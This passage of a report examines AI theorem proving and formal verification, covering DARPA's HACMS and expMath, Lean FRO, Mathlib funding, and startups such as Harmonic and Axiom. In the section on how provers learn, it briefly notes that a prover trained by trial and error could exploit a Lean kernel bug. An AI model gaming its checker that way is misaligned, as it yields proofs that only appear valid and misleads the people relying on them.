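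So the teams building provers are now in much the same position as the institution that ARIA decided not to create. DARPA told applicants that it had no plan to drop teams partway through, so many of them may compete until 2029 with companies that have far larger budgets. The evaluators' work seems more likely to last. Companies have reason to publicise their best results, and independent tests on unseen lemmas would give everyone else something to compare those results with. DARPA also strongly encourages teams to release their work as open source, which could make tools such as Lea useful whichever company supplies the model.

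### What carries over to software

DARPA's expMath programme is for pure mathematics. One applicant asked whether the agency would consider software verification when evaluating the programme's techniques, and it answered "No" in the FAQ. It gave similar answers about engineering, business and compilers.

Some of the ability to find mathematical proofs should still carry over to software. Lean checks theorems about prime numbers and sorting functions with the same kernel, and proofs about programs need lemmas too. But proofs about programs can be enormous. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the proof for the seL4 microkernel runs to about 480,000 lines, nearly 50 times the length of the code. They list managing such large proofs among the field's unsolved problems. A system that is good at finding elegant lemmas may not be good at repairing thousands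 of routine ones after a programmer changes the code.

Translation will probably carry over less well. A published theorem is already fairly precise and written for experts, whereas the people who run a hospital may never have written down exactly what its software must do. The hidden-lemma test starts from a stated theorem, so an AI could score 90% without working out what is worth proving. One national security benefit that DARPA's call mentions is AI that could provably keep software consistent with requirements written in ordinary language, but the programme's metrics don't measure this.

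Part of NYU's design could help with specifications, though. Lea's extension for Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, distinguishes "verified" results from "audited" ones. "Verified" means that the proof passed the machine checks. Only a mathematician can mark a result as audited, after checking that the formal statement means the same as the paper's. The software removes that mark if anyone changes the statement, the proof or a project file they depend on. A company could treat safety specifications the same way, so that an engineer's approval of last year's version would not automatically apply to this year's.

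### HACMS: verified code under attack

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) is a much better precedent for useful verified software. Its researchers set out to protect real vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. They assumed attackers knew the complete design and had all the source code, but had no physical access and could not exploit faulty hardware.

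A Red Team of professional attackers was first given six weeks to examine the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. While the quadcopter was flying, they commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

The defenders then had three phases of 18 months each. In the first, they rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, and about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines were new, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They wrote many parts in Ivory, a language designed to prevent the memory errors that attackers often exploit. They proved that the quadcopter's software was free of such errors, that it would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any valid message reaching the aircraft would eventually affect the motors. This last proof did not cover jamming, which could stop a message from arriving. The Red Team had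 another six weeks and the full source code, and failed to break in.

These proofs covered much less than the one for seL4, which establishes that the kernel's code does everything its specification requires. The defenders could not have verified all 80,000 lines so thoroughly, so they chose to prove a few properties that would block remote attacks.

In the second phase they used seL4 to contain software they had not verified. The kernel divided the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, one for the verified code that communicated with the ground and one for ordinary Linux and a camera application. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter similarly. This time the Red Team received full administrator access to the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in. It destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying but could not escape the partition or disrupt the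 flight. DARPA later repeated the attack on the helicopter with two test pilots on board, who noticed no effect on its flight.

For the third phase, the defenders added a verified monitor that overrides other commands to keep the helicopter within a set area. The monitor withstood both malware loaded by a dishonest maintenance worker and malware preinstalled in a supplied camera.

The Red Team's failures are good evidence, because it started with more information than most real attackers would have. But they don't show how the system would handle stolen credentials or faulty chips, and a proof can still rest on a mistaken assumption. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language. Researchers who tested it with random programs found bugs in an unverified part and in CompCert's model of the hardware. In the verified middle section, they found none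 of the errors that turned up in every other compiler they tested.

### What it cost and how far it spread

Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took 22 person-years, somewhat below ARIA's figure. The team spent two designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and nine on methods and tools. CompCert took only three person-years, for about 42,000 lines of code and proof. Part of the difference may lie in the specifications. It is easy to state that a correct compiler produces a program that behaves like the one it received, but nobody has found a comparably short statement of what a kernel should do. AI that writes proofs would therefore remove much of the labour from a project like seL4, but people would still have to get a long specification right.

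DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and reports that parts of the government and of the defence and commercial industries have adopted them. It does not say how many systems are in service.

In 2017, Fisher and her colleagues wanted military buyers to start requiring proofs in their contracts. Suppliers would then have to learn the methods, and could reuse them in civilian products such as insulin pumps. The John McCain National Defense Authorization Act later included a weaker clause, which told the Department of Defense to study such methods. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher credits HACMS with this clause.

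Several of the obstacles they described in 2017 came from the labour and skill that proofs required, which AI could reduce. Proofs delayed products, verified code often ran slower because each optimisation needed its own proof, and a 2006 estimate put the number of formal-methods experts worldwide at fewer than 5,000. But companies also had little financial reason to pay for proofs, because they were generally not liable for the damage caused by their bugs.

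The methods that fit into ordinary software development guaranteed much less. Facebook was already running its tool Infer on thousands of code changes a day. Infer could check a change in under ten minutes, and programmers had to fix what it found before they could submit their code. But it ruled out only a few kinds of error, such as using a pointer that refers to nothing.

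## Shared free tools: Lean, Mathlib and the AI for Math Fund

Anyone who trains an AI to write proofs needs a checker, a library of definitions to build on, and existing proofs to learn from. Many developers use Lean, a free proof checker, and Mathlib, its free library of definitions and proofs. A company with little reason to pay for proofs about its own products has even less reason to pay for software that checks other people's proofs. Philanthropists have funded improvements to Lean since 2023 and to Mathlib since 2025. The separate AI for Math Fund supports AI tools for mathematics, many of which work with Lean and Mathlib.

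### Why donors expect small gifts to go far

Suppose an improvement to Lean costs $5m and would save each of ten companies $1m. The improvement is worth making because it would save $10m in total, but no single company would spend $5m to save $1m. This is the usual problem with public goods, which people can use without paying and without leaving less for others. A donor can solve it by paying the $5m, and every later user benefits at almost no extra cost.

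University structures and incentives are poorly suited to making software faster and easier to use, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Convergent Research* (2023), the record of a $1,967,868 grant for Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in *Accelerating mathematics* (2026) that universities are typically unwilling to hire people to extend a formal library, because mathematicians have not traditionally recognised the skill. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that runs funds for donors, describes its grants in *AI for Math Fund* as support for important projects that no single academic or industrial laboratory has an incentive to take on.

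A small gift has a large effect only if many people use the result and nobody else would soon have paid for it. Lean's popularity is easy to document, but it is much harder to establish what companies would have done without the donors.

### The organisation that develops Lean

Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) in July 2023. A focused research organisation is a nonprofit whose full-time team builds one piece of scientific infrastructure for a few years and then disbands. *Lean FRO*, a page by Convergent Research, the nonprofit that set it up, describes a five-year mission, which would end in mid-2028. In *Report from the FRO*, Breitner (2025), one of the Lean FRO's engineers, listed about 20 team members.

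Besides Sloan, early supporters included Simons Foundation International and the Richard Merkin Foundation. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the algorithmic trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10m, half to Lean FRO and half to Mathlib. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* explains that Lean FRO's half was to make Lean easier to use by adding natural-language features and better connecting ordinary and formal mathematics. Breitner says it created a new team for tools and user experience. XTX Markets announced further support in September 2026.

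Lean will need a maintainer after 2028. In its plan for 2024–25, Lean FRO said it wanted to become a permanent foundation, like those that look after Linux and the programming language Rust. ARIA's toolkit will also need a maintainer.

### What Lean FRO is building for AI

Lean FRO used to publish yearly plans. In September 2026 it began planning six months at a time because, it says, the field is "changing too quickly to commit to a plan a year ahead". Its current plan runs to February 2027 and treats AI agents as major users of Lean.

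Much of the work is on tactics, commands that tell Lean to find part of a proof by itself. The most general of these is called grind. The Lean home page shows it proving a claim equivalent to this one: no whole numbers x and y satisfy both

27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45 and −10 ≤ 7x − 9y ≤ 4.

Fractions can satisfy both conditions. If x and y are both 1.5, the two expressions equal 36 and −3. A proof therefore has to use the fact that x and y are whole numbers. Together the conditions force x and y to lie between about 0.6 and 2.4, so each must be 1 or 2, which leaves four pairs to check:

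| x, y | 11x + 13y | 7x − 9y | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 24 | −2 | 24 is below 27 |
| 1, 2 | 37 | −11 | −11 is below −10 |
| 2, 1 | 35 | 5 | 5 is above 4 |
| 2, 2 | 48 | −4 | 48 is above 45 |

A Lean user can just type "grind" without working any of this out. The kernel then checks the proof that the tactic finds.

Another tactic, bv_decide, handles the fixed-size numbers that computers use. An 8-bit number can't exceed 255, and adding 1 to 255 gives 0, so x + 1 isn't always greater than x as it is in ordinary arithmetic. The tactic turns a claim about these numbers into a logical formula about individual bits and searches for values that make the claim false. Other developers already build on both tactics. Cryspen's *This Month in Hax* (2026) reports that users of its Rust verification tool can now choose between them, and gives the cipher ChaCha20 as an example.

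AI-written proofs are becoming a major use of both tactics. Lean FRO wants to let users combine the two, and to make them fail quickly with an explanation when they can't find a proof. An agent may try hundreds of steps, so a tactic that runs for minutes before failing delays the whole search. Agents use Lean through lean-beam, a program available as a preview. Lean FRO plans to finish it and ship it with every copy of Lean because customers asked for that.

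For software, Lean FRO is improving a tool that breaks the verification of a program into small claims. Take a program that finds the largest number in a list. It remembers the first number, goes through the rest, and replaces the number it remembers whenever it meets a larger one. The programmer states a fact that should hold throughout: the remembered number is at least as large as every number seen so far. The tool then generates three claims:

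- The fact holds at the start, when the program has seen only the first number.
- If it holds before the program looks at another number, it still holds afterwards.
- If it holds when the list runs out, the remembered number is at least as large as everything in the list.

Tactics or an AI can prove each claim separately. Lean FRO is also changing the language so that programmers can write such claims inside the program. Lean FRO describes these features as building blocks that let other teams verify real software. The features would be useful to ARIA's cybersecurity teams.

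In a project called Hex, Lean FRO's staff write specifications for computer algebra libraries, and AI agents write both the programs and the proofs. Lean FRO says the results already compete with the best unverified software. Algebra is a favourable case because mathematics already defines the right answers precisely. Another project, Palomar, is a public register of results that Lean has checked. It records the exact statement proved and the libraries used, so readers can see what a claimed proof establishes. Lean FRO also plans to make it routine to recheck proofs with independent checkers, partly in response to a problem logged as issue #14576.

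Lean FRO has decided not to build a debugger, although users keep asking for one. It thinks AI agents are already very good at isolating bugs and that a debugger "matters less every month". Dalrymple reasoned similarly when he cancelled ARIA's machine-learning award.

### Paying people to review Mathlib

Mathlib had about 1.56 million lines in June 2024 and more than 1.9 million when the Mathlib Initiative wrote its plan for the year starting October 2025. By then, over 500 people had contributed. Experts must review every contribution before it is added, and the Initiative identified the wait for review as the main limit on growth. About 300 contributions were awaiting review, with a median wait of around two weeks.

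Gerko's other $5m was used to set up the Initiative, part of Renaissance Philanthropy, to deal with this. It planned to pay research mathematicians to work through the queue, and to answer 90% of submissions within a week by September 2026. It also planned tools to extract AI training data from the library.

Buzzard reports that new features have been entering Mathlib far faster since the Initiative began. He gives no figures for this, and his count of over 2,000 open contributions probably includes many that are not waiting for a reviewer. Even so, this is the best evidence that a small gift can have a large effect. Volunteers had already done most of the work, and a few paid reviewers could get it into use.

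Buzzard is less hopeful about spending money on the mathematics itself. Mathlib lacks hundreds of definitions that modern research uses. One is the automorphic representation, a central object in the Langlands programme, which is a large set of connected and mostly unproved conjectures. Until somebody defines it in Lean, no AI can state or prove those conjectures there. Buzzard notes that AI did well on Paul Erdős's problems partly because they are always easy to state.

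Writing the missing definitions requires people who understand both the mathematics and Lean. Buzzard trains some of them at Imperial, but technology companies keep hiring them away. Donors can pay their salaries, but extra money doesn't quickly produce more of them.

### The AI for Math Fund

XTX Markets and Renaissance Philanthropy launched the AI for Math Fund in December 2024. *AI for Math Fund announcement* (Constantin, 2024) gave its size as $9.2m. In September 2025 the fund awarded $18m to 29 projects, an average of about $620,000 each. Terence Tao, who advises the fund, says it doubled the total because it had so many good applications.

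In March 2026, Renaissance Philanthropy announced another $13.5m for the AI for Math Fund, bringing the total to $31.5m. The announcement is dated 5 March 2025, but the year must be a misprint, because the text refers to the 2025 winners and sets a deadline of 30 March 2026. The fund's own page also dates the announcement to March 2026. Of the new money, $10.5m is for grants of $100,000 to $1m, each lasting one to two years, and $3m is for smaller grants and activities such as workshops. Decisions on the larger grants were due in August 2026. Renaissance Philanthropy requires recipients to make all their code, data and research openly available.

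The fund favours projects that are "less likely to happen in a business-as-usual scenario", which is similar to ARIA's requirement for its own programmes. Some of the first awards met the fund's test better than others.

A number theory project probably meets it best. Mathlib holds about 100,000 results, while the L-functions and Modular Forms Database, an online encyclopedia of number theory, holds more than a billion. MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery* describes a plan to make the database's entries searchable from Mathlib as precise statements that nobody has yet formally proved. An AI could then find facts that help with a proof, and only the few it used would need formal proofs.

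Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why this would be useful. One step depends on a certain curve having only finitely many points with rational coordinates, which software can confirm easily but hardly anyone could prove by hand. The researchers also want to reuse the results of the thousands of years of computer time that went into building the database. But until someone proves an entry in Lean, any proof that uses it is only as reliable as the database. The work suits a grant because it needs the database editors' cooperation and careful agreement on definitions, and would give no company a competitive advantage.

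Imperial College London's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* describes Buzzard's two-year project to build a public collection of formal statements of theorems from recent journals. The collection gives AI developers problems for training and testing their models. Building it also requires many definitions that Mathlib lacks.

The case is weaker for a project on translating whole research papers into Lean, which EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025) describes. Such translation was an unsolved problem when the fund chose its winners, but within a year systems such as Theo were starting to do it. EPFL's tools will at least be open source, so researchers can inspect and adapt them.

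The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* reports a more speculative award, for proof assistants that would combine a language model's flexibility with strict internal logic. If this worked, it could replace much of what Lean does now. A company that already relies on Lean seems very unlikely to fund it.

All four announcements describe aims, so they can't show whether the fund chose well. Nearly all of the 29 projects concern mathematics, so their benefits for software are mostly indirect, through better provers and translation tools.

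### Who depends on Lean

Lean FRO's *About* includes a history of who has used Lean. Leading AI laboratories and large technology companies appear in it repeatedly:

| Organisation | Use of Lean |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Harmonic | Aristotle, which reached gold-medal standard in 2025 |
| ByteDance | Seed Prover, which reached silver-medal standard in 2025 |
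| Anthropic | Formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem |
| OpenAI | Checking its Navier–Stokes results |
| Microsoft | Verifying cryptographic code that it uses in its products |
| Amazon | Verifying Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what |

Amazon uses Lean to help verify ordinary software. Its engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved security properties of the model. The production code is a separate program in Rust. The engineers run both on the same inputs and look for differences, so they rely on testing, rather than proof, to show that the production code matches the model.

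Amazon also uses Lean to prove that the policy language for its AI agents is correct. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook, who leads this work, says the scariest failures come from agents whose policy permits something its designers never intended. He claims formal verification eliminates this risk, but a proof about the policy language doesn't show that a customer wrote the right policy.

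### Would companies have paid or built their own?

Lean might have become widely used without the donors. It was ten years old when Lean FRO began, and volunteers had started Mathlib in 2017. Sloan already called Lean the clear frontrunner when it made its grant in 2023. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's medal-level result only a year later, in 2024, and would very probably have used Lean without the donors' support. The donors deserve more credit for later improvements, such as grind, which Lean FRO released in August 2025, and faster reviews at Mathlib.

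Companies have also started to pay. In February 2026, Harmonic announced its first gift, of $300,000, in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. Harmonic describes Lean as the backbone of its mission, but gave 6% of what Gerko had given Lean FRO. This roughly fits the public-goods argument, which predicts that a company that depends heavily on a free tool will contribute something, but much less than the tool is worth to it.

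Amazon's gift is harder to reconcile with the argument. In July 2026 Amazon announced long-term support for Lean FRO and called it the largest donation in the organization's history. It did not publish the sum, which must be more than $5m if Gerko's gift counts as a single donation. According to Computer Weekly, Amazon wants Lean to stay outside the company so that customers, auditors and regulators can inspect the tools behind its proofs. It also expects to benefit from libraries that other people write. Amazon could have acted on these commercial reasons without the earlier donors. It already relied on Lean, and it employs Lean FRO's chief architect, de Moura, as a senior scientist.

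But Amazon's money arrived three years after Lean FRO began, when Lean was much better and AI had made proofs far cheaper to produce. If the philanthropists had waited for a company to go first, Lean might have had fewer full-time staff in those years. The early gifts therefore probably made more difference than gifts of the same size would now.

A company could also have built a substitute. The verified compiler CompCert offers a rough guide to the cost. It took about one person-year per 14,000 lines of code and proof. At that rate, a library of 1.9 million lines would take about 136 person-years, or about $40m if each expert cost $300,000 a year. The comparison is crude, since writing a compiler and formalising topology take different skills and AI has since reduced the labour, but a frontier laboratory could easily afford it.

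Most companies would not have needed to go that far. They could have used Lean as it was in 2023 and improved it privately, or adopted an older proof assistant such as Isabelle or Rocq. So the donations probably didn't decide whether the largest laboratories would have AI that finds proofs, though they may have brought it forward somewhat by improving tools that the laboratories use. The difference is likely to be larger for everyone else, because universities, small companies and public programmes get the same improvements, and different groups can still combine their proofs.

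### When AI can write the library

AI agents may soon make much of this unnecessary by writing such libraries themselves. In July 2026 somebody submitted a proof of 1.2 million lines, written by AI with human guidance, to a public Lean leaderboard. It was nearly two-thirds as long as Mathlib had been nine months earlier. If agents can write this much for one theorem, paying people to review a few hundred lines at a time looks like a slow way to grow a library.

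A library's length is a poor measure of its value, though. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible layer, Mathlib, and an unintelligible one he calls "Mathslop". Lean's kernel would accept both, but people would struggle to learn from Mathslop or build on it.

Definitions, like specifications, are harder to check than proofs, because Lean will accept a wrong definition. When someone asked Buzzard what would convince him that an AI had correctly defined reductive groups, which the Langlands programme depends on, he suggested a proof of the theorem that classifies them. A wrong definition would probably make that theorem false, so a proof would be strong evidence that the definition was right. In early 2026 he thought AI could not produce such a proof alone. That judgement may already be out of date, given how much mathematics Anthropic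 had to formalise for Fermat's Last Theorem.

Definitions in different libraries can each be correct and still be incompatible. If one AI-written library lets a network contain a link from a point to itself and another forbids it, both choices are reasonable, but a theorem from one library can't simply be used in the other. Companies may also see no reason to share their libraries. In an online discussion of Buzzard's question about an AI-written library, Wang (2026) predicted that each company would end up with a private copy, especially once a major open problem seemed within reach.

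Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative launched Tau Ceti, a free library, in July 2026 to try to prevent this. AI agents write everything in it and review each other's work. People decide which mathematics to add and write the review rules, which require agents to look for wrong definitions and for theorems that are true only because they have no content. Tau Ceti builds on the human-made Mathlib and follows its design decisions about how the parts fit together. Reductive groups are among the topics to be added. The organisers expect trust in definitions to grow as agents prove more theorems from them, much as Buzzard suggested.

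Tau Ceti is a new, self-described experiment, so it is too early to say whether AI reviewers catch enough mistakes. But it suggests that donors should now spend less on human labour for routine proofs, which is becoming poor value, and more on the work that still needs people: choosing what to formalise, checking definitions and keeping everything compatible.

The computing also costs money. Tau Ceti expects contributors to pay for the AI that writes their proofs, and says it has hardly any budget even for reviewing them. It wants its largest contributors to cover the reviews with money, credits or their own models. This will test the donors' argument fairly directly, because the companies best able to pay are also the most able to keep a private library instead.

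## Verification as a business: the theorem-proving startups

Some of the companies that rely most on Lean are startups set up to find proofs with AI. Investors have put about $642m into five such companies since September 2024. Harmonic and Axiom Math received 87% of it. Both started with pure mathematics and now want to verify software as well.

### Why investors expect proof to pay

The founders' first argument is that, during training, Lean can grade an AI's work more consistently than people can. People get tired and may reward an answer because it sounds convincing, while Lean applies the same rules to every proof.

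Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025), the paper on the company's prover, describes an error in the prover's informal argument for a contest problem. The error was the claim that a strictly decreasing sequence of positive whole numbers can continue forever only if it eventually becomes constant, which is contradictory because a strictly decreasing sequence falls at every step. A tired marker might miss this, but Lean can't accept such a step, and the prover repaired the argument while writing the formal version.

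The second argument is that AI-written code will make people pay for proof. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) cites a Carnegie Mellon study that found AI coding tools can speed up development but make the code worse. Testing finds many of the resulting bugs, but Clark Barrett, a co-founder of the startup &Truth, points out in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that testers never know whether they have found them all.

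Two partners at Menlo Ventures, which led Axiom's largest round, argue in SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) that language models produce plausible output without any guarantee, and that no future generation of models will change this. They are right about the guarantee. But any developer, including the laboratories that make the models, can connect a language model to Lean. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect demand for proofs, but a much weaker reason to expect startups to meet it.

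Private money arrives quickly. Carina Hong founded Axiom in March 2025, and about a year later it had raised $264m and had some 20 employees. By comparison, DARPA took almost 11 months to go from its call for proposals to the start of UCLA's contract.

### How a prover learns from Lean

Harmonic's paper describes the training of its prover, Aristotle, in some detail. The basic loop has four steps:

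1. An AI translates a mathematical statement into Lean, and corrects the translation when Lean reports errors.
2. The prover looks at what remains to be proved and proposes the next command.
3. Lean runs the command. It either rejects it or returns the goals that are still open.
4. When no goals remain, the proof is complete. Harmonic trains the prover on the proofs it has found, leaves out the trivial ones, and starts again.

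A simple logic problem illustrates the middle steps. Suppose Ann is coming to dinner, and so is either Bob or Carol. The prover has to show that either Ann and Bob are coming, or Ann and Carol are. One command splits the problem into two goals, one where Bob is coming and one where Carol is, and the prover has to prove both.

In Bob's case, the prover must choose which half of the conclusion to aim for. If it chooses "Ann and Carol", Lean allows the step, but nobody could finish the proof, because nothing implies that Carol is coming. Lean's rejections therefore aren't enough to guide the search. The prover must also estimate which goals it can still reach, and it learns to do this from goals that it proved, disproved or failed to prove after a lot of effort. It tries the most promising command first, then works on the hardest goal that the command leaves, because a single impossible goal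 makes the attempt fail. It also tries to prove the opposite of each goal, so that it can abandon false ones early.

The loop can start with a weak prover. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Lean picks out the successful attempt automatically, whereas a person would have to read all 100. Training on that proof raises the chance of success on similar problems. Harmonic also makes use of failed attempts, by turning any intermediate goal the prover proved into a separate training problem.

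For hard problems, Aristotle writes an informal proof and divides it into short lemmas. It translates these into Lean, tries to prove them, and revises the list if some fail. Harmonic can also retrain the model on its attempts at a problem it is still trying to solve.

The first step is the weak point because if the AI mistranslates a statement, Lean will still accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, and the prover will learn from it. When Harmonic has an informal proof to compare with, it uses another AI to judge whether the formal proof matches, but unlike Lean, that AI can accept a proof that only looks right.

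Lean isn't infallible either. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that in summer 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. A prover that learns by trial and error could learn to exploit such a bug.

### Who has raised what

| Company | Investment | Latest valuation | Product |
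|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $75m (September 2024), $100m (July 2025), $120m (November 2025) | $1.45bn | Aristotle, a prover for mathematics, now extended to software and chips |
| Axiom Math | $64m (October 2025), $200m (March 2026) | $1.6bn | AxiomProver, which translates problems into Lean and proves them |
| &Truth | $70m (October 2026) | Not announced | Tools to check code in different languages against formal requirements |
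| Lanyon AI | $10.6m (August 2026) | Not announced | An agent that produces code and proofs from one specification |
| Sequent | $2.2m (November 2026) | Not announced | Alan, which proves that code obeys safety rules |

Harmonic was valued at $325m when it raised its first $75m, and its valuation more than quadrupled over the next 14 months. &Truth has no comparable record. According to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*, Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist, started the company in early 2026 with Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore and Chris Hsu, who used to run Kilometre Capital.

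Three other companies do similar work. Logical Intelligence was negotiating an investment in early 2026 at a valuation of up to $2bn, according to vc.ru's *Бывший глава отдела ИИ в Meta*, which cites the Financial Times. Theorem specialises in verifying programs and has worked with Anthropic. Math Inc. has a prover called Gauss, which the timeline on the Lean website credits with formalising a proof about the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions.

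### Contest scores and outside trials

Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which matches a gold-medal score. Harmonic's staff translated the problem statements into Lean by hand, so the result doesn't show that Aristotle could have translated them itself. Aristotle did everything after the translation, using a model with more than 200 billion parameters and running many attempts in parallel. Harmonic published the five proofs, so anyone can confirm the result by running the checker and comparing the formal statements with the originals.

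Axiom's best-known result is a perfect score of 120 on the Putnam, a very hard mathematics exam for North American undergraduates, which the company announced in December 2025. The best student scored 110, according to ZenML's summary of a talk by Axiom. But wal.sh's *AxiomProver* (2026), a personal web page, states that the system had solved eight of the 12 problems by the deadline and took several more days to solve the other four. At ten points per problem, AxiomProver would have scored about 80 in the time allowed to students, well behind the best of them.

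Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that by May 2026, five peer-reviewed journals had accepted human-written papers based on Axiom's proofs. Their acceptance is useful outside evidence because referees judge whether a result is new and worth publishing, which Lean can't do.

For software, the companies compete on VERINA, a benchmark of programs that an AI must write and verify. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's NVentures backs Harmonic AI in funding round for mathematical superintelligence* (2026) reports a score of 96.8% for Aristotle. TraeAI reports 187 out of 189 for Axiom. Logical Intelligence (2026) claims 100% for its agent, Aleph, and says the benchmark's developers confirmed the score. If all three faced the same 189 problems, only six separate the best from the worst, so VERINA scores are no longer much use to a buyer.

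Logical Intelligence also reports results on VeriSoftBench, a benchmark for verifying real software. Aleph scored 94%, Aristotle 69% and Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro 65%. The company benefits when its rivals score low, and it claims outside confirmation only for its VERINA results.

Independent researchers have found Aristotle useful for filling in parts of a proof. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026), on a fast method for multiplying large numbers, gave Aristotle lemmas without proofs, and Aristotle wrote a significant portion of the proof code. In Reservoir's *Clawristotle* (2026), a person chose the theorem and fixed the definitions, general-purpose agents from Anthropic and Google wrote the Lean code, and Aristotle worked on the hard lemmas. The first such project took ten days and cost about $6,300.

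Aristotle did much worse with whole research papers. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that it worked on one paper for 40 hours and left gaps at the two deepest points of the argument. On another, it ran for 24 hours and produced a 24-line file whose only theorem had no proof. The LeanMarathon system completed both papers, but its developers chose the test and presumably knew how to get the best results from their own system.

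### The Stacks Project

In November 2026, Axiom announced its largest piece of work, a translation of the Stacks Project into the Lean language. The Stacks Project is a free online reference on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Johan de Jong, a mathematician at Columbia University, started it in 2005, and it runs from college-level algebra to current research. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents translated its roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or around 2,100 lines per page.

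Later results in the Stacks Project depend on earlier ones, so a bad definition near the beginning could cause problems throughout. Axiom gave its agents a loose hierarchy and otherwise let them find their own tasks and work in parallel. One of the company's Lean experts taught the agents what good mathematical code looks like, and Hong says they have since learned more about it on their own.

The result could be very useful. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom describes algebraic geometry as a "huge black hole" in formalised mathematics, where researchers had little to build on if they wanted to check new work in Lean. The new library is roughly six times the size of Mathlib, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

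But these claims come from Axiom's staff, and Mehta mentions no outside check. Length alone wouldn't prevent such a check. Also in November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified the proof about a day later, after running several independent proof checkers.

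The same checkers could test Axiom's proofs, but checking the statements would take much longer. To accept a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, people have to judge whether one formal statement and the definitions it uses are correct. The Stacks Project contains thousands of definitions and theorems, all meant for reuse, and somebody has to compare each formal version with the original. Until mathematicians have done this for at least a good sample, nobody outside Axiom can know how much of it the agents translated correctly.

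Axiom's work on finite groups is one reason to think the effort is worthwhile. According to Axiom Math, its engineers found counterexamples to a claim a published proof relied on while they were formalising that proof. Other proofs of the theorem still stand, and Axiom's mathematicians wrote a new one.

### From theorems to software

Most software isn't written in Lean. To prove anything about a C program, somebody first has to describe mathematically what C's instructions do, and the proof then depends on that description as well as on the specification.

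In July 2025, Harmonic named verified software for blockchain, finance and aerospace as a market, according to the announcement carried in SVDaily's *Harmonic Lands $100 Million Series B* (2025). Fifteen months later, it extended Aristotle to C and to Verilog, a language for designing chips. In CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, the US fusion laboratory DIII-D reported that it gave Aristotle one research paper and a 254-word prompt, and that within four hours the model had recreated part of the software that controls the laboratory's reactor. The speed is impressive, but the account omits what Aristotle proved about the software. Chipmakers including Nvidia are testing the product, according to Inc. Russia. Nvidia is also an investor in Harmonic, so its interest is weaker evidence than that of a company with no stake.

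Theorem's project with Anthropic has better-documented results. Many open-source libraries come with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Each test contains the requirement that no input should cause a crash. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Anthropic's model Claude turned these tests into formal specifications, then proved that 239 entry points in 123 libraries, the places where outside data enters, met them. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

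The proofs apply to the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The work also exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One of them, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory.

Starting from fuzz tests avoids the need to write specifications from scratch, but the resulting specifications are weak. For example, an image decoder that always returned a blank picture would meet a specification that only rules out crashes. The guarantees also cover only single-threaded RISC-V programs running in a simplified model of Linux, and most computers and phones use other processors.

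&Truth makes the boldest claims about speed. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) reports the company's claim that AI speeds up verification at least 100 times and that its own automation adds another factor of 100, for a combined speedup of at least 10,000 times. At 10,000 times the speed, the 11 person-years spent proving seL4 correct would shrink to about two hours of work. &Truth published no benchmark results to support these claims.

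The nearest thing to evidence comes from a researcher who joined &Truth in August 2026. Inc. Russia reports that a tool she built with colleagues verified the protocol behind the messaging app Signal in half a day, for less than $500. A similar job had taken three specialists five months. The tool was a few hundred times faster in elapsed time, which is remarkable but far short of 10,000 times.

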